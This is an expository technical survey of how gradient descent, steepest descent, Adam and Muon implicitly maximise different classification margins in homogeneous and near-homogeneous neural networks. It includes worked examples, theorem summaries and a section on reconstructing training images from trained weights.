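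Only the direction of θ affects the predictions of a homogeneous network. The normalised margin is the smallest score yΦ(θ; x) on the training set, divided by ‖θ‖^L. For a linear classifier, L is 1 and this is the ordinary margin.

*On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) uses a data set of two inputs, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both labelled +1. A network with two hidden units can fit it in several ways.

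| Weights | Score on each input | Squared length of θ | Normalised margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w₁ = (0, 2), v₁ = 2, second unit zero | 1 | 8 | 0.125 |
| The same weights doubled | 4 | 32 | 0.125 |
| One unit pointing at each input | 1 | 3.88 | 0.258 |

The largest possible margin here is 0.258, however many hidden units the network has. A unit that responds to both inputs has to point upwards, and it then needs large weights because both inputs are only ¼ high.

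### The theorem of Lyu and Li

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that training raises the normalised margin under four assumptions:

- The network is homogeneous.
- The loss is exponential-tailed, like the exponential or logistic loss.
- The output depends on the weights regularly enough for the chain rule of calculus to hold, which is true of ReLU networks despite their kinks.
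- At some point in training, the total loss falls below a threshold.

For the exponential loss, the threshold is 1. When the total training loss is below 1, each example's loss is also below 1, so every score is positive and the network classifies the whole training set correctly. The theorem does not cover how training brings the loss below this threshold.

From then on, gradient flow drives the loss to zero, the weights grow without limit, and the smoothed margin never falls. The smoothed margin is

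ln(1/𝓛) / ‖θ‖^L,

where 𝓛 is the total exponential loss. Since 𝓛 lies between the largest single loss and n times that loss, the smoothed margin is below the normalised margin by at most ln n/‖θ‖^L. For the weights in the first row of the table it is 0.038. Doubling the weights raises it to 0.103, and it approaches 0.125 as they grow further. The normalised margin itself can dip for a while, but never below a value that the smoothed margin has already reached.

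Lyu and Li also showed that after time t, the length of the weight vector θ is of order (ln t)^(1/L) and the loss is of order 1/(t(ln t)^(2−2/L)). With L = 1, these are the rates for linear classifiers. The results extend to more than two classes. For gradient descent with finite steps, the proof requires small steps and a network whose output is a twice differentiable function of the weights, which excludes ReLU networks.

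### Why the smoothed margin never falls

The proof for gradient flow uses little more than the chain rule. Let q₁, …, qₙ be the scores of the training examples, and let ρ be the length of θ.

1. Homogeneity means that q(cθ) = c^L q(θ) for each score q. Differentiating both sides with respect to c and setting c = 1 gives Euler's identity, θ·∇q = Lq. For a single unit v max(0, w·x), for example, v and w each contribute one copy of the output, which gives L = 2.
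2. Gradient flow moves θ with velocity e^(−q₁)∇q₁ + … + e^(−qₙ)∇qₙ. By Euler's identity, the scalar product of θ with this velocity is B = L(e^(−q₁)q₁ + … + e^(−qₙ)qₙ). No single loss exceeds the total, so every score is at least ln(1/𝓛), and B is at least L𝓛 ln(1/𝓛). Once 𝓛 is below 1, B is therefore positive.
3. The velocity has a radial part along θ, which changes its length, and a tangential part at right angles, which changes its direction. The radial speed is B/ρ. Let T be the tangential speed. The loss falls at a rate equal to the squared speed, B²/ρ² + T².
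4. The quantity ln ln(1/𝓛) rises at this rate divided by 𝓛 ln(1/𝓛). By step 2, the divisor is at most B/L, so ln ln(1/𝓛) rises at a rate of at least LB/ρ² + LT²/B.
5. The logarithm of the smoothed margin is ln ln(1/𝓛) − L ln ρ. Since ln ρ rises at the rate B/ρ², the logarithm of the smoothed margin rises at a rate of at least LT²/B, which is never negative.

The smoothed margin therefore rises whenever θ changes direction. The threshold matters because ln(1/𝓛) is negative when 𝓛 is above 1, so step 2 no longer ensures that B is positive.

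The corresponding proof for linear classifiers used the convex hull of the signed examples to compare the weights with the best separator. The proof for networks compares the smoothed margin only with its own earlier values, so it does not show how close the margin gets to its maximum.

### Where the direction of the weights ends up

The smoothed margin can't rise without limit, because the scores of a network with weights of length 1 are bounded. There must therefore be moments when θ hardly turns. At such moments its velocity is nearly parallel to θ, so θ is close to a multiple of e^(−q₁)∇q₁ + … + e^(−qₙ)∇qₙ. As the weights grow, only examples with nearly the lowest score contribute noticeably to this sum.

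In the limit, these facts become the KKT conditions for the problem of finding the shortest θ with all scores at least 1. The conditions require that

θ = α₁∇q₁ + … + αₙ∇qₙ,

where no αᵢ is negative and αᵢ is zero for any score above 1. A θ whose lowest score is exactly 1 has a normalised margin of 1/‖θ‖^L, so the shortest θ has the largest normalised margin. Lyu and Li proved that every limit point of the direction of θ is the direction of a KKT point.

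This left open whether the direction converges. Lyu and Li constructed a smooth homogeneous function for which it circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, ruled this out for standard homogeneous networks by proving that the direction travels only a finite distance. The proof assumes the network is definable, a technical condition that excludes endless oscillation. Networks built from linear, convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling layers satisfy it.

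If the direction converges, the normalised score of every training example converges too. Ji and Telgarsky plotted these scores during training on CIFAR-10. The scores settled in a version of AlexNet without biases, which is homogeneous of order 5, and in a DenseNet, which the theorem does not cover because it has biases and skip connections.

Lyu and Li also describe the limit in terms of support vector machines. If the gradient ∇Φ(θ; x) at the limit serves as the feature vector of each input x, θ points in the maximum-margin direction for those features. This result is limited because training also determines the features, and other weights might have produced better ones.

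### Training longer on handwritten digits

Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. With a constant learning rate of 0.01, the normalised margin was about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ after 10,000 passes through the data and was still rising slowly. When they instead increased the learning rate as the loss fell, much like normalised gradient descent, the normalised margin reached about 1.2 × 10⁻³ in the same number of passes, nearly seven times as much. By then the loss was below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, far below the smallest positive number that double-precision arithmetic can represent.

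At a constant learning rate, 10,000 passes through the training data left the margin far below what training could reach. The margin kept rising even in networks with biases and with small random batches, neither of which the theorem covers.

### KKT points that are not optima

For a linear classifier, only the maximum-margin solution satisfies the KKT conditions. For a deep network, the conditions are necessary for the largest margin but not sufficient, just as a zero slope is necessary for the minimum of a smooth function but also occurs at other points. Lyu and Li note a stronger analogous result for weights that minimise the loss plus a penalty on ‖θ‖². As the penalty goes to zero, the normalised margin of these weights approaches its maximum, but gradient descent may not find these weights.

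Vardi and colleagues asked when the KKT point that gradient flow reaches is a true optimum. It is always a global optimum for fully connected linear networks of any depth. These networks have no ReLUs and compute w·x, where w is the product of all their weight matrices. The length of w is at most the product of the norms of the L layers. If the best linear classifier has margin γ, w must have length at least 1/γ to give every example a score of at least 1, so the squared norms of the layers must add up to at least L(1/γ)^(2/L). Gradient flow keeps the difference between the squared norms of neighbouring layers constant, so the ratio of their norms approaches 1 as they grow. Ji and Telgarsky had already proved that the layers line up with one another and that w approaches the maximum-margin direction. Together, these results show that gradient flow attains the minimum in the limit.

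ReLU networks have no such guarantee. In the data set with inputs (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), suppose the first hidden unit initially responds to both inputs, with v₁ positive, and the second outputs zero on both. The second unit's gradient is then zero, so it never changes. The first unit grows without limit, and its w₁ turns towards (0, 1) because the two inputs pull it equally to the right and left. If the network is rescaled to give scores of 1, the second unit shrinks to zero and the first approaches w₁ = (0, 2), v₁ = 2, as in the first row of the earlier table.

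These weights satisfy the KKT conditions with α₁ = α₂ = 2, but they are not even a local optimum. For any small positive ε, consider the weights

w₁ = (ε/2, 2 − 2ε), v₁ = 2, w₂ = (−√(2ε), 0), v₂ = √(2ε).

On (1, ¼) only the first unit is active, and the score is 2(ε/2 + ½ − ε/2) = 1. On (−1, ¼) the first unit contributes 1 − 2ε and the second contributes 2ε, for a total of 1 again. The squared length of θ is 8 − 4ε + 17ε²/4, which is less than 8. With ε = 0.1 it is 7.64, and the normalised margin rises from 0.125 to 0.131. The KKT conditions do not reflect this improvement because they involve only first-order changes. When a unit starts at zero, changing both its weights by a small amount δ changes the output only in proportion to δ².

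Gradient flow therefore ends with less than half of the largest possible margin, which is 0.258. This fraction can be arbitrarily small. If the two inputs are 0.01 high instead of ¼, gradient flow ends at a normalised margin of 0.005, while the largest possible is 0.25.

This outcome depends on the initial weights. If every weight vector starts in a random direction, the two-unit network meets the conditions about 0.6% of the time, counting both assignments of the units. A network with 100 random hidden units almost certainly has some that respond to only one of the inputs. The example disproves a general guarantee but does not show that failure is common in large networks.

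Vardi and colleagues found that whether a network maximises the margin depends heavily on its architecture. Their analysis includes diagonal networks, in which each input coordinate passes through its own chain of weights before the last layer adds the results.

| Network | Condition on the limit | Guaranteed optimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected linear, any depth | none | global |
| Two-layer diagonal linear | none | none |
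| Two-layer diagonal linear | every hidden unit has non-zero weights | global |
| Two-layer fully connected ReLU | every hidden unit has non-zero weights | none |
| Two-layer fully connected ReLU | every hidden unit gets a non-zero input from every training example | local |
| Two-layer convolutional, linear or ReLU | every hidden unit gets a non-zero input from every training example | none |
| Diagonal with three or more layers, linear or ReLU | every hidden unit gets a non-zero input from every training example | none |

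Training often ends without any hidden unit at zero, so the guarantee for two-layer diagonal linear networks may apply fairly widely. For ReLU networks, even the strongest condition in the table ensures only a local optimum.

### Margins of weights, functions and inputs

The normalised margin measures scores relative to the length of the weights, so it depends on how a network represents its function. A two-layer diagonal linear network computes u₁v₁x₁ + … + u_d v_d x_d, so it can represent the same functions as a linear classifier with weights wⱼ = uⱼvⱼ. But producing a given wⱼ requires uⱼ² + vⱼ² to be at least 2|wⱼ|, so the shortest θ that gives scores of at least 1 minimises |w₁| + … + |w_d|. The diagonal network's best weights therefore maximise the ℓ1 margin of the linear classifier, as in boosting, while those of a fully connected linear network maximise its Euclidean margin.

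With a single training input (1, 2), labelled +1, the Euclidean maximum-margin direction is (1, 2) and the ℓ1 maximum-margin direction is (0, 1). Gradient flow on the diagonal network may converge to neither. If u and v both start at (1, 0), the second coordinate has zero gradient and stays at zero, so the classifier converges to the direction (1, 0). Its ℓ1-normalised margin is half the largest possible.

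The margin equals the distance from the nearest input to the boundary in a linear classifier, but not in a deep network. Moving an input by a distance s changes the output of a fully connected ReLU network with weights of length 1 by at most s, so every training example is at least as far from the boundary as the normalised margin. The true distance can be much larger. In the example with two hidden units, each input is 0.25 from the region where its score stops being positive for the solution with a normalised margin of 0.125, and 1.03 from it for the solution with a margin of 0.258.

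Lyu and Li found that training for longer noticeably increased this distance on both training and test images. However, a larger normalised margin does not guarantee a large distance. Vardi and colleagues cite a later proof that gradient flow on two-layer ReLU networks can be biased towards non-robust solutions, where small changes to an input can change its predicted label.

### Infinitely wide networks

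The ReLU counterexample works because neither hidden unit starts in a useful direction. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, Chizat and Bach (2020) avoided this problem by studying two-layer networks with infinitely many hidden units that initially cover every direction. They proved that if training converges in direction, the limit has the largest margin of any function such a network can compute.

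Here the margin is a property of the function rather than of its weights. Chizat and Bach divide the lowest score by the function's variation norm, which is essentially the smallest squared length of θ among networks of any width that compute the function. They therefore obtain a global optimum of a convex problem, even though training is not convex in the weights. On the two inputs that are ¼ high, the largest such margin is again 0.258.

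Chizat and Bach assume without proof that the direction converges. Their main theorem requires a smooth activation, such as the square of a ReLU. For ordinary ReLUs they have only a partial result, with an extra assumption that they call "arguably too strong". The theorem also does not specify how many hidden units or how much training time is enough. Ji and Telgarsky proved a version for finitely many squared-ReLU units. In their version, the margin comes within 4ε of the best if, at some point in training, the units' directions cover the sphere to within ε and are already within ε of their final positions.

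Training only the output layer maximises a different margin, because the hidden units then act as fixed random features and gradient descent finds the Euclidean maximum-margin classifier for them. In the limit of infinite width, this classifier is a support vector machine with a fixed kernel. Training both layers instead favours functions that depend on only a few directions, because the variation norm acts like an ℓ1 norm over hidden units.

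This difference matters when the labels depend on only a few directions in the data. Let R be the radius and let Δ be the distance between the two classes after the best possible projection onto r dimensions. Apart from constants that depend on r and smaller terms, Chizat and Bach's bound on the error after training both layers is

(R/Δ)^((r+3)/2) / √n,

with an exponent that is in fact slightly larger. For the kernel classifier, they prove the bound only with r equal to the full dimension d. If two directions are enough and d is 15, the exponent is about 2.5 with both layers trained and about 9 with only the output layer.

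They tested this on data with nine clusters arranged in a 3 × 3 grid in the first two coordinates. Each cluster had a random label, and the other coordinates were noise. In ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden units, training both layers gave a lower average test error over 20 runs than training only the output layer. They designed the data to have the structure that makes the bound favourable, so the experiment supports the proposed mechanism but does not show how often real data have such structure.

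In another experiment, Chizat and Bach started the network with very large random weights. Its classifier first approached the maximum-margin solution for a fixed kernel, determined by the initial weights, and only later moved towards the one for the variation norm. A network may therefore spend much of its training approaching a different maximum-margin solution from the one it converges to in the limit.

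### Recovering the training images

The KKT conditions can be tested on trained networks, because they imply that the weights are a combination of gradients at the training examples that lie on the margin. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) used this relation in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* to work backwards from the weights to the training images.

Their method takes the trained θ as given and searches for inputs xᵢ and coefficients αᵢ that minimise

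‖θ − Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)‖²,

with penalties for negative coefficients and for pixel values outside the allowed range. The number of training images is unknown, so the search uses at least twice as many candidates as there could be images and assigns half of them to each class. Surplus candidates do no harm, since they can have coefficients of zero.

Haim and colleagues first tested the search on a three-layer network trained on 20 points placed on a circle with alternating labels. Starting from 100 random candidates, the search recovered all 20 points, with some noise.

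They then trained networks of the same kind on 500 images, either handwritten digits labelled odd or even, or CIFAR-10 photographs labelled as animals or vehicles. The digit network reached a test accuracy of 88.0%, and the CIFAR network reached 77.6%. The CIFAR network has about 4.1 million weights, each of which gives one equation. This is more than the number of unknowns, since the 1,000 candidate images and their coefficients contain about 3.1 million. The search recovered dozens of recognisable training images from each network.

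The successes also fit the theory, since the good reconstructions were of images on the margin, the only ones that can have positive coefficients. The method even worked on a non-homogeneous network, with biases in all its hidden layers. *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023) bases a similar method on an extension of the theorem to several classes.

These results are good evidence that the KKT equation holds approximately after a finite amount of training, at least in small experiments. They do not show that the networks reached the largest margin, because KKT points with smaller margins satisfy the same equation. The training was also unusual in that it lasted a million passes through the data and started with very small weights in the first layer, which considerably improved the reconstructions. Larger training sets made reconstruction harder. Haim and colleagues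 also picked the best results by comparing the candidates with the real training images, which an attacker would not have.

The equation can also have many solutions. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) shows this for two-layer ReLU networks when some nonzero vector h is perpendicular to every training input. Each input x can then be replaced with x + h and x − h, each with half of x's coefficient. The hidden units' weight vectors are combinations of training inputs, so they are perpendicular to h, and the units respond to the new inputs exactly as they did to x. The h terms cancel in the sum, so the new data set also satisfies the KKT conditions. With 500 CIFAR images in 3,072 dimensions, there are at least 2,572 linearly independent choices of h. Knowing the allowed range of pixel values limits how far the inputs can move, but *Data Reconstruction* (2026) still describes the method's theoretical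 foundations as incomplete.

### Biases and skip connections

Most practical networks have biases or skip connections, so they are not homogeneous. Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, extended the theory to networks that are nearly homogeneous when their weights are large. A simple example is

f(θ; x) = v max(0, w·x + b) + c.

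The bias b scales together with w, so it preserves homogeneity, but the bias c breaks it, because doubling θ only doubles c while multiplying the rest of the output by four. As a result, θ·∇f equals 2f − c instead of the 2f given by Euler's identity. This error has size |c|, which is at most ‖θ‖. The output can grow like ‖θ‖², so the error becomes small relative to the output as the weights grow.

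Cai and colleagues call a network near-homogeneous of order M if the error in Euler's identity grows no faster than ‖θ‖^(M−1), with similar limits on the size of the output and its gradient. They show that this definition covers VGG networks, ResNets and DenseNets without normalisation layers, and smooth activations such as GELU.

The loss also has to fall below a lower threshold than before. In the example, the total exponential loss must be below e^(−‖θ‖) instead of 1. When ‖θ‖ is 10, that is about 0.00005. The proof then follows a corrected version of the smoothed margin,

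(ln(1/𝓛) − ‖θ‖) / ‖θ‖²,

where the subtracted term allows for the error in Euler's identity. Under gradient flow, this quantity increases and approaches the normalised margin, and the direction of θ converges.

If the leading part of a near-homogeneous network (described below) can separate the data, the network can meet the new threshold by scaling up the separating weights far enough. Training may not find such weights, but Cai and colleagues proved that it does for one two-layer network with skip connections, starting from zero on symmetric, linearly separable data.

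To show that the limit is a KKT point, they also assume that the network's gradient is continuous and behaves regularly for large weights, which excludes ReLUs. The margin problem is that of the network's leading part, the limit of f(rθ; x)/r^M as r goes to infinity, rather than that of the original network. In the example, the leading part is v max(0, w·x + b), without the bias c. The skip connections in a ResNet typically disappear in the same way, although they are important to how the network works at ordinary weight sizes.

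Convergence to this limit can be extremely slow. The theorem gives an upper bound of order (ln t)^(−1/M) on the relative gap between the corrected margin and the normalised margin. For ResNet-50 without normalisation layers, M is 50, so halving this bound requires ln t to grow by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. The actual gap may shrink faster, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

Cai and colleagues extended their results to gradient descent with steps of any fixed size, if the network is twice differentiable and the loss first becomes small enough for that step size. Their definition of near-homogeneity excludes normalisation layers and softmax attention, whose outputs stay bounded however large the weights become. The theorem therefore doesn't cover standard ResNets, which use normalisation layers, or most large language models, which use both normalisation layers and softmax attention.

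## How the optimiser decides which margin grows, 2018 to 2026

The theorems for deep networks concern gradient descent, but developers train most large language models with Adam and, more recently, with Muon. These optimisers update the weights differently, so each favours a different margin.

### One data set, several margins

A linear classifier's margin depends on the norm used to measure the size of w. Three common choices are the Euclidean norm (the length of w), the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute weights) and the ℓ∞ norm (the largest absolute weight). For a single signed example, (2, 1), the direction of w that gives the largest margin is different under each norm.

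| Norm of the weights | Best direction | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ1 | (1, 0) | 2 |
| Euclidean | (2, 1) | 2.24 |
| ℓ∞ | (1, 1) | 3 |

The ℓ1 norm favours using few features and the ℓ∞ norm favours using all of them equally. The sizes of the three margins are not comparable, because each has its own unit.

The choice of norm can make a large difference to generalisation. Suppose each input has 10,000 features, each +1 or −1 at random, and the label is the first feature. The separator that uses only this feature scores 1 on every example. In the Euclidean norm, R is 100 and γ is 1, so R²/γ² is 10,000. The ℓ1 bound replaces R with the largest coordinate, which is 1, and depends on the number of features only through its logarithm, ln 10,000 ≈ 9. The main term of the Rademacher bound falls to 10 percentage points after four million examples in the Euclidean case and after about 7,900 in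 the ℓ1 case.

The maximum-margin classifiers also differ greatly in accuracy on new data. With 100 training examples, the largest possible ℓ1 margin is 1, and a classifier reaches it only if every feature it uses matches all 100 labels. Almost certainly only the first feature does, so the ℓ1 classifier makes no errors on new data. The Euclidean classifier can raise its margin from 1 to about 10 by fitting chance patterns in the other 9,999 features. On a new example, those features typically add random noise ten times as large as the first feature's contribution to the score, so the classifier is wrong about 46% of the time. The ℓ∞ classifier gives nearly every feature the same absolute weight and is wrong almost 50% of the time.

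The ranking reverses on other data. If each of the 10,000 features independently agrees with the label 55% of the time, an equally weighted vote of all the features is almost never wrong, while any single feature is wrong 45% of the time.

### Steepest descent

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, connected the norm to the optimiser. They studied steepest descent, which generalises gradient descent to any norm. At each step it picks the change v in the weights that minimises

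∇𝓛·v + ½‖v‖²,

where ∇𝓛 is the gradient of the loss. With the Euclidean norm, this is gradient descent. With the ℓ1 norm, it is coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient entry. With the ℓ∞ norm, it is sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount, up or down. On the single example (2, 1), starting from zero, each method moves straight along its own best direction in the table.

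Gunasekar and colleagues proved that steepest descent with the exponential loss and small enough steps reaches, in the limit, the largest margin for its own norm on every separable data set and from any starting point. AdaBoost's link with the ℓ1 margin is a special case, and the proof adapts an earlier proof for boosting.

With infinitely small steps, the earlier proof for gradient flow extends to steepest descent in any norm. The only change is to replace the gradient's length, G, with its dual norm, which is the largest scalar product of the negative gradient with any vector of norm 1. Steepest descent moves w at this new speed G in the chosen norm, so the rest of the proof still holds. If w starts at zero and there are n examples, the margin in that norm is therefore at least γ − ln n/‖w‖.

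The exponential tail is essential here. For the squared loss, Gunasekar and colleagues gave an example with two training inputs in which the final weights depend on the step size. Even with infinitely small steps, the final weights are not the smallest solution in the norm that defines the method. Early steps have a lasting effect under the squared loss because the weights converge to a finite point. Their effect becomes negligible under the exponential loss, since the weights grow without limit.

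With AdaGrad, a popular method, the final direction of the weights can depend on the starting point and the step size, even under the exponential loss. AdaGrad divides the gradient for each weight by the square root of the sum of that weight's past squared gradients. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that these sums stay finite on separable data, so the first few gradients permanently affect the relative step sizes.

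### From linear classifiers to networks

Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024), in *Flavors of Margin*, extended the result to homogeneous networks. Once the total exponential loss is below 1, steepest descent with infinitely small steps never lowers the smoothed margin for its own norm. Every limit point of the direction of the weights is the direction of a KKT point of the corresponding margin problem. The first version of their theorem established this only for norms whose square is a smooth function, which excluded coordinate descent and sign descent. A later revision covers every norm. As with gradient descent, a KKT point need not have the largest margin. (Tsilivis and colleagues name margins after the dual norm, so their "ℓ1 margin" is the ℓ∞ margin here.)

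They also tested whether the right margin improves generalisation. A small network with few non-zero weights labelled random inputs, and wider networks learned from these labels. Coordinate descent should suit this task, since a small ℓ1 norm favours sparse weights. It produced more runs with high test accuracy, but those were not always the runs with the largest ℓ1 margins.

In a more direct test, Tsilivis and colleagues trained networks by gradient descent until they fitted the training set, then switched to coordinate descent. Test accuracy improved only slightly, far less than with coordinate descent from the start. The switched networks ended with smaller ℓ1 margins than those that stayed with gradient descent. In this task, much of the benefit of coordinate descent came from early training, before the margin theorems apply.

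### Adam's two biases

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m of its gradients and v of its squared gradients. With learning rate η, each step changes the weight by

−η m / (√v + ε),

where ε is a small constant, 10⁻⁸ by default in the software library PyTorch, that prevents division by zero. If the gradient g changes slowly, m is close to g and √v is close to |g|. As long as |g| is much larger than ε, every weight moves by about η, as in sign descent. When |g| is much smaller than ε, the step is about ηg/ε, as in gradient descent.

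On separable data the gradients shrink to zero, so any positive ε eventually dominates in Adam's denominator. The first analyses, published by Bohan Wang and co-authors in 2021 and 2022, therefore found a bias towards the Euclidean margin. In *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) removed ε and proved that Adam then drives a linear classifier towards the largest ℓ∞ margin for a general class of learning-rate schedules. For some of these schedules this takes only polynomial time, whereas the margin gap under gradient descent shrinks as 1/ln t.

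Both theorems are correct, so what matters in practice is which limit a training run gets near. The time scales are easy to see in a simplified Adam without running averages, trained from zero on the single example (2, 1) with the exponential loss, ε = 10⁻⁸ and very small steps. The two weights first grow at nearly the same rate. By the time the loss has fallen to ε, the learning rates add up to about 6.4 and w is about (6.2, 6.1), close to the ℓ∞ direction. The method then behaves increasingly like gradient descent, adding multiples of (2, 1) ever more slowly. For the ratio of the two weights to reach 1.5, halfway between the ℓ∞ and Euclidean solutions, the learning rates must add up to about 7 × 10¹². At a constant learning rate of 0.001, the first phase takes about 6,400 steps and the second about 7 × 10¹⁵.

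*On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* proves that this delay occurs for linear classifiers in general. If the learning rate falls like t^(−a), with a between 1/3 and 1, Adam's steps start to resemble those of gradient descent after a time of order (ln(1/ε))^(1/(1−a)). Reaching a given Euclidean margin larger than that of the ℓ∞ solutions takes a time that grows as a power of 1/ε. If the learning rate falls like 1/t, the first time becomes a power of 1/ε and the second becomes exponential in a power of 1/ε.

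In experiments with 64 training examples in 128 dimensions, the smallest ε was 10⁻¹¹. When the steps were within about 6% of gradient descent's, 83% of the gap between the ℓ∞ solution's Euclidean margin and the largest possible Euclidean margin remained. The late change of direction can raise or lower the error on new data, depending on the distribution.

Tsilivis and colleagues saw the same order of events in a two-layer network trained to distinguish two handwritten digits. With the default ε, Adam first increased the ℓ∞ margin and shifted to the Euclidean margin only after the loss had fallen below about 10⁻⁷. Training and test accuracy had levelled off long before then, so few ordinary runs would last long enough to reach the second phase.

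### The learning rate enters

For deep networks, Gronich and Vardi again set ε to zero in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (February 2026). They proved that Adam's limit is a KKT point for the ℓ∞ margin if the learning rate falls faster than t^(1/L − 1), where L is the order of homogeneity. For a two-layer network, that means faster than 1/√t. The proof assumes that the direction of the weights converges, that the limiting direction has a positive margin, and that the network is a smooth function of its weights. It therefore excludes ordinary ReLU networks, unless the gradients of their scores, suitably rescaled, also converge.

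Many training runs use a constant or slowly falling learning rate instead. *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, November 2026) showed that the bias can then be quite different. The results below are for a network of order 3 and a learning rate proportional to t^α.

| Learning rate | What Adam favours, with ε = 0 |
| --- | --- |
| α below −2/3 | the ℓ∞ margin, if the network is smooth |
| α from −2/3 to −1/6 | the ℓ∞ margin, if the gradient's direction converges and no entry vanishes in the limit |
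| α above −1/6, including a constant rate | a weighted Euclidean margin that depends on the training path |

The reason is that v can shrink only slowly. Each step multiplies it by at least β₂, a setting of Adam that is usually 0.999. Suppose the learning rate η is constant. If every weight kept moving by η per step, the weights would grow in proportion to t and the scores of an order-3 network in proportion to t³. The gradients would then shrink much faster than v can, so old gradients would dominate v and make the steps smaller. The two effects balance when each step multiplies the loss by about √β₂. With β₂ = 0.999, the loss takes about 4,600 steps to fall tenfold, whatever the learning rate.

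At this balance the scores grow in proportion to t, so the weights grow like t^(1/3) and the step sizes shrink like t^(−2/3). Each new squared gradient makes up only about t^(−4/3) of v, and these shares have a finite sum. The relative sizes of v for different weights therefore settle at values that still reflect early training. From then on, Adam acts like gradient descent with momentum and a separate fixed multiplier for each weight.

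Its limit is a KKT point for minimising

√ω₁θ₁² + … + √ω_pθ_p²

with every score at least 1. Here θⱼ is the j-th weight, and ωⱼ is the limit of its v after correcting for the steady decay. Weights that had large gradients early on have a large ωⱼ and cost more. It is the same dependence on history that Gunasekar and colleagues had found in AdaGrad.

Gronich and Vardi also proved that no fixed margin could describe the limit in this regime. They used a deep linear network with one unit per layer and two training inputs, both labelled +1 and proportional to (B, 1) and (M, 0). For large M, the second input strongly affects the early gradients but does not lie on the margin at the end. By varying only the initial weights, they could steer training to any point in a region of weights that give the first input a score of 1. A fixed measure of size that explained all these limits would have to be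 constant across the region. By combining many such data sets, they showed that it would have to be constant everywhere. For wider deep linear networks, they ruled out every convex measure, including every norm.

They then trained three-layer ReLU networks on 1,024 images to distinguish even digits from odd ones. With ε = 0, the learning rate that fell fastest gave the largest ℓ∞ margin, while constant and nearly constant rates gave small margins that decreased. With the default ε, the margins were similar for most of training, and the schedules kept their order to the end. This supports the theory's account of which margins grow, but the experiment did not test whether a schedule with a larger ℓ∞ margin also gives lower test error.

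### Muon and the matrix diag(2, 1)

Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix instead of a list. Multiplying a vector by a matrix rotates or reflects it, stretches it along perpendicular axes, then rotates or reflects it again. The stretch factors are the matrix's singular values, and the largest is its spectral norm. The matrix's Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

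Idealised Muon replaces every non-zero singular value of the gradient with 1 before taking a step. Apart from momentum, this is steepest descent for the spectral norm, with a step length that does not depend on the gradient's size. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) reports that Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis proved in 2025 that idealised Muon reaches the largest spectral margin on separable data. Gronich and Vardi's February paper extended the result to KKT points in smooth homogeneous networks, using the largest spectral norm of any layer.

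Computing singular values exactly is expensive, so the practical version divides the gradient matrix by its Frobenius norm plus a constant ε, usually 10⁻⁷. It then applies the polynomial

p(s) = 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

to the singular values five times, using only matrix multiplications. This brings most of them roughly to 1. Wu and colleagues proved that, with small enough steps, this version reaches the largest Frobenius margin of a linear classifier, the same as gradient descent.

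Once the gradient is far smaller than ε, dividing by its norm plus ε is nearly the same as dividing by ε. The resulting singular values are tiny, so each application of p multiplies them by about 3.4445, and five applications multiply them by about 485. The update is therefore about 485/ε times the gradient. Wu and colleagues showed that the remaining differences from gradient descent add up to a finite amount, which cannot affect the final direction. They proved the same for momentum with the logistic loss.

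Their simplest case has a single signed example, the matrix diag(2, 1), with 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The weight matrix starts at zero and keeps the diagonal form diag(a, b), so the score is 2a + b. The Frobenius norm of diag(a, b) is the Euclidean norm of (a, b), and its spectral norm is the ℓ∞ norm of (a, b), so the best direction under each norm is the same as for the vector (2, 1).

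With ε = 0, practical Muon finds neither. It scales the singular values to 0.894 and 0.447, and five applications of p turn these into 0.689 and 1.114. Every step goes in this direction, so the smaller singular value ends up with the larger weight.

| Method | Final ratio a/b | Frobenius margin | Spectral margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Practical Muon, ε above 0 | 2 | 2.24 | 2.50 |
| Idealised Muon | 1 | 2.12 | 3.00 |
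| Practical Muon, ε = 0 | 0.62 | 1.90 | 2.24 |

Applying p more times does not solve this, because its values keep jumping around instead of settling at 1. The polynomial 1.5s − 0.5s³ does settle, and Wu and colleagues used it to recover the spectral margin even for a fixed positive ε. However, the number of applications must grow during training, and their formula requires 69 at step one million, compared with the usual five.

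As with Adam, training may end long before the limit is reached. The update is approximately 485/ε times the gradient only when the gradient is well below ε/485, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, which on this example means a loss below 10⁻¹⁰. While the gradient's norm is at least a hundred times ε, practical Muon moves in nearly the same direction as it would with ε = 0. On this example that lasts until the loss falls to about 4 × 10⁻⁶, so the third row of the table describes a run that stops before then better than the first row does. The direction changes as the gradient shrinks further. When the gradient's norm equals ε, the update's diagonal entries are 1.11 and 0.72, a ratio of about 1.5.

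### How far real training fits the assumptions

All these margin theorems assume that the model can classify every training example correctly and that the loss goes to zero. Small image classifiers often meet the first condition. A language model predicting the next word usually can't meet it, because the same words may be followed by different ones in different documents. The loss then has a positive minimum, and no weights give every observed continuation the highest score.

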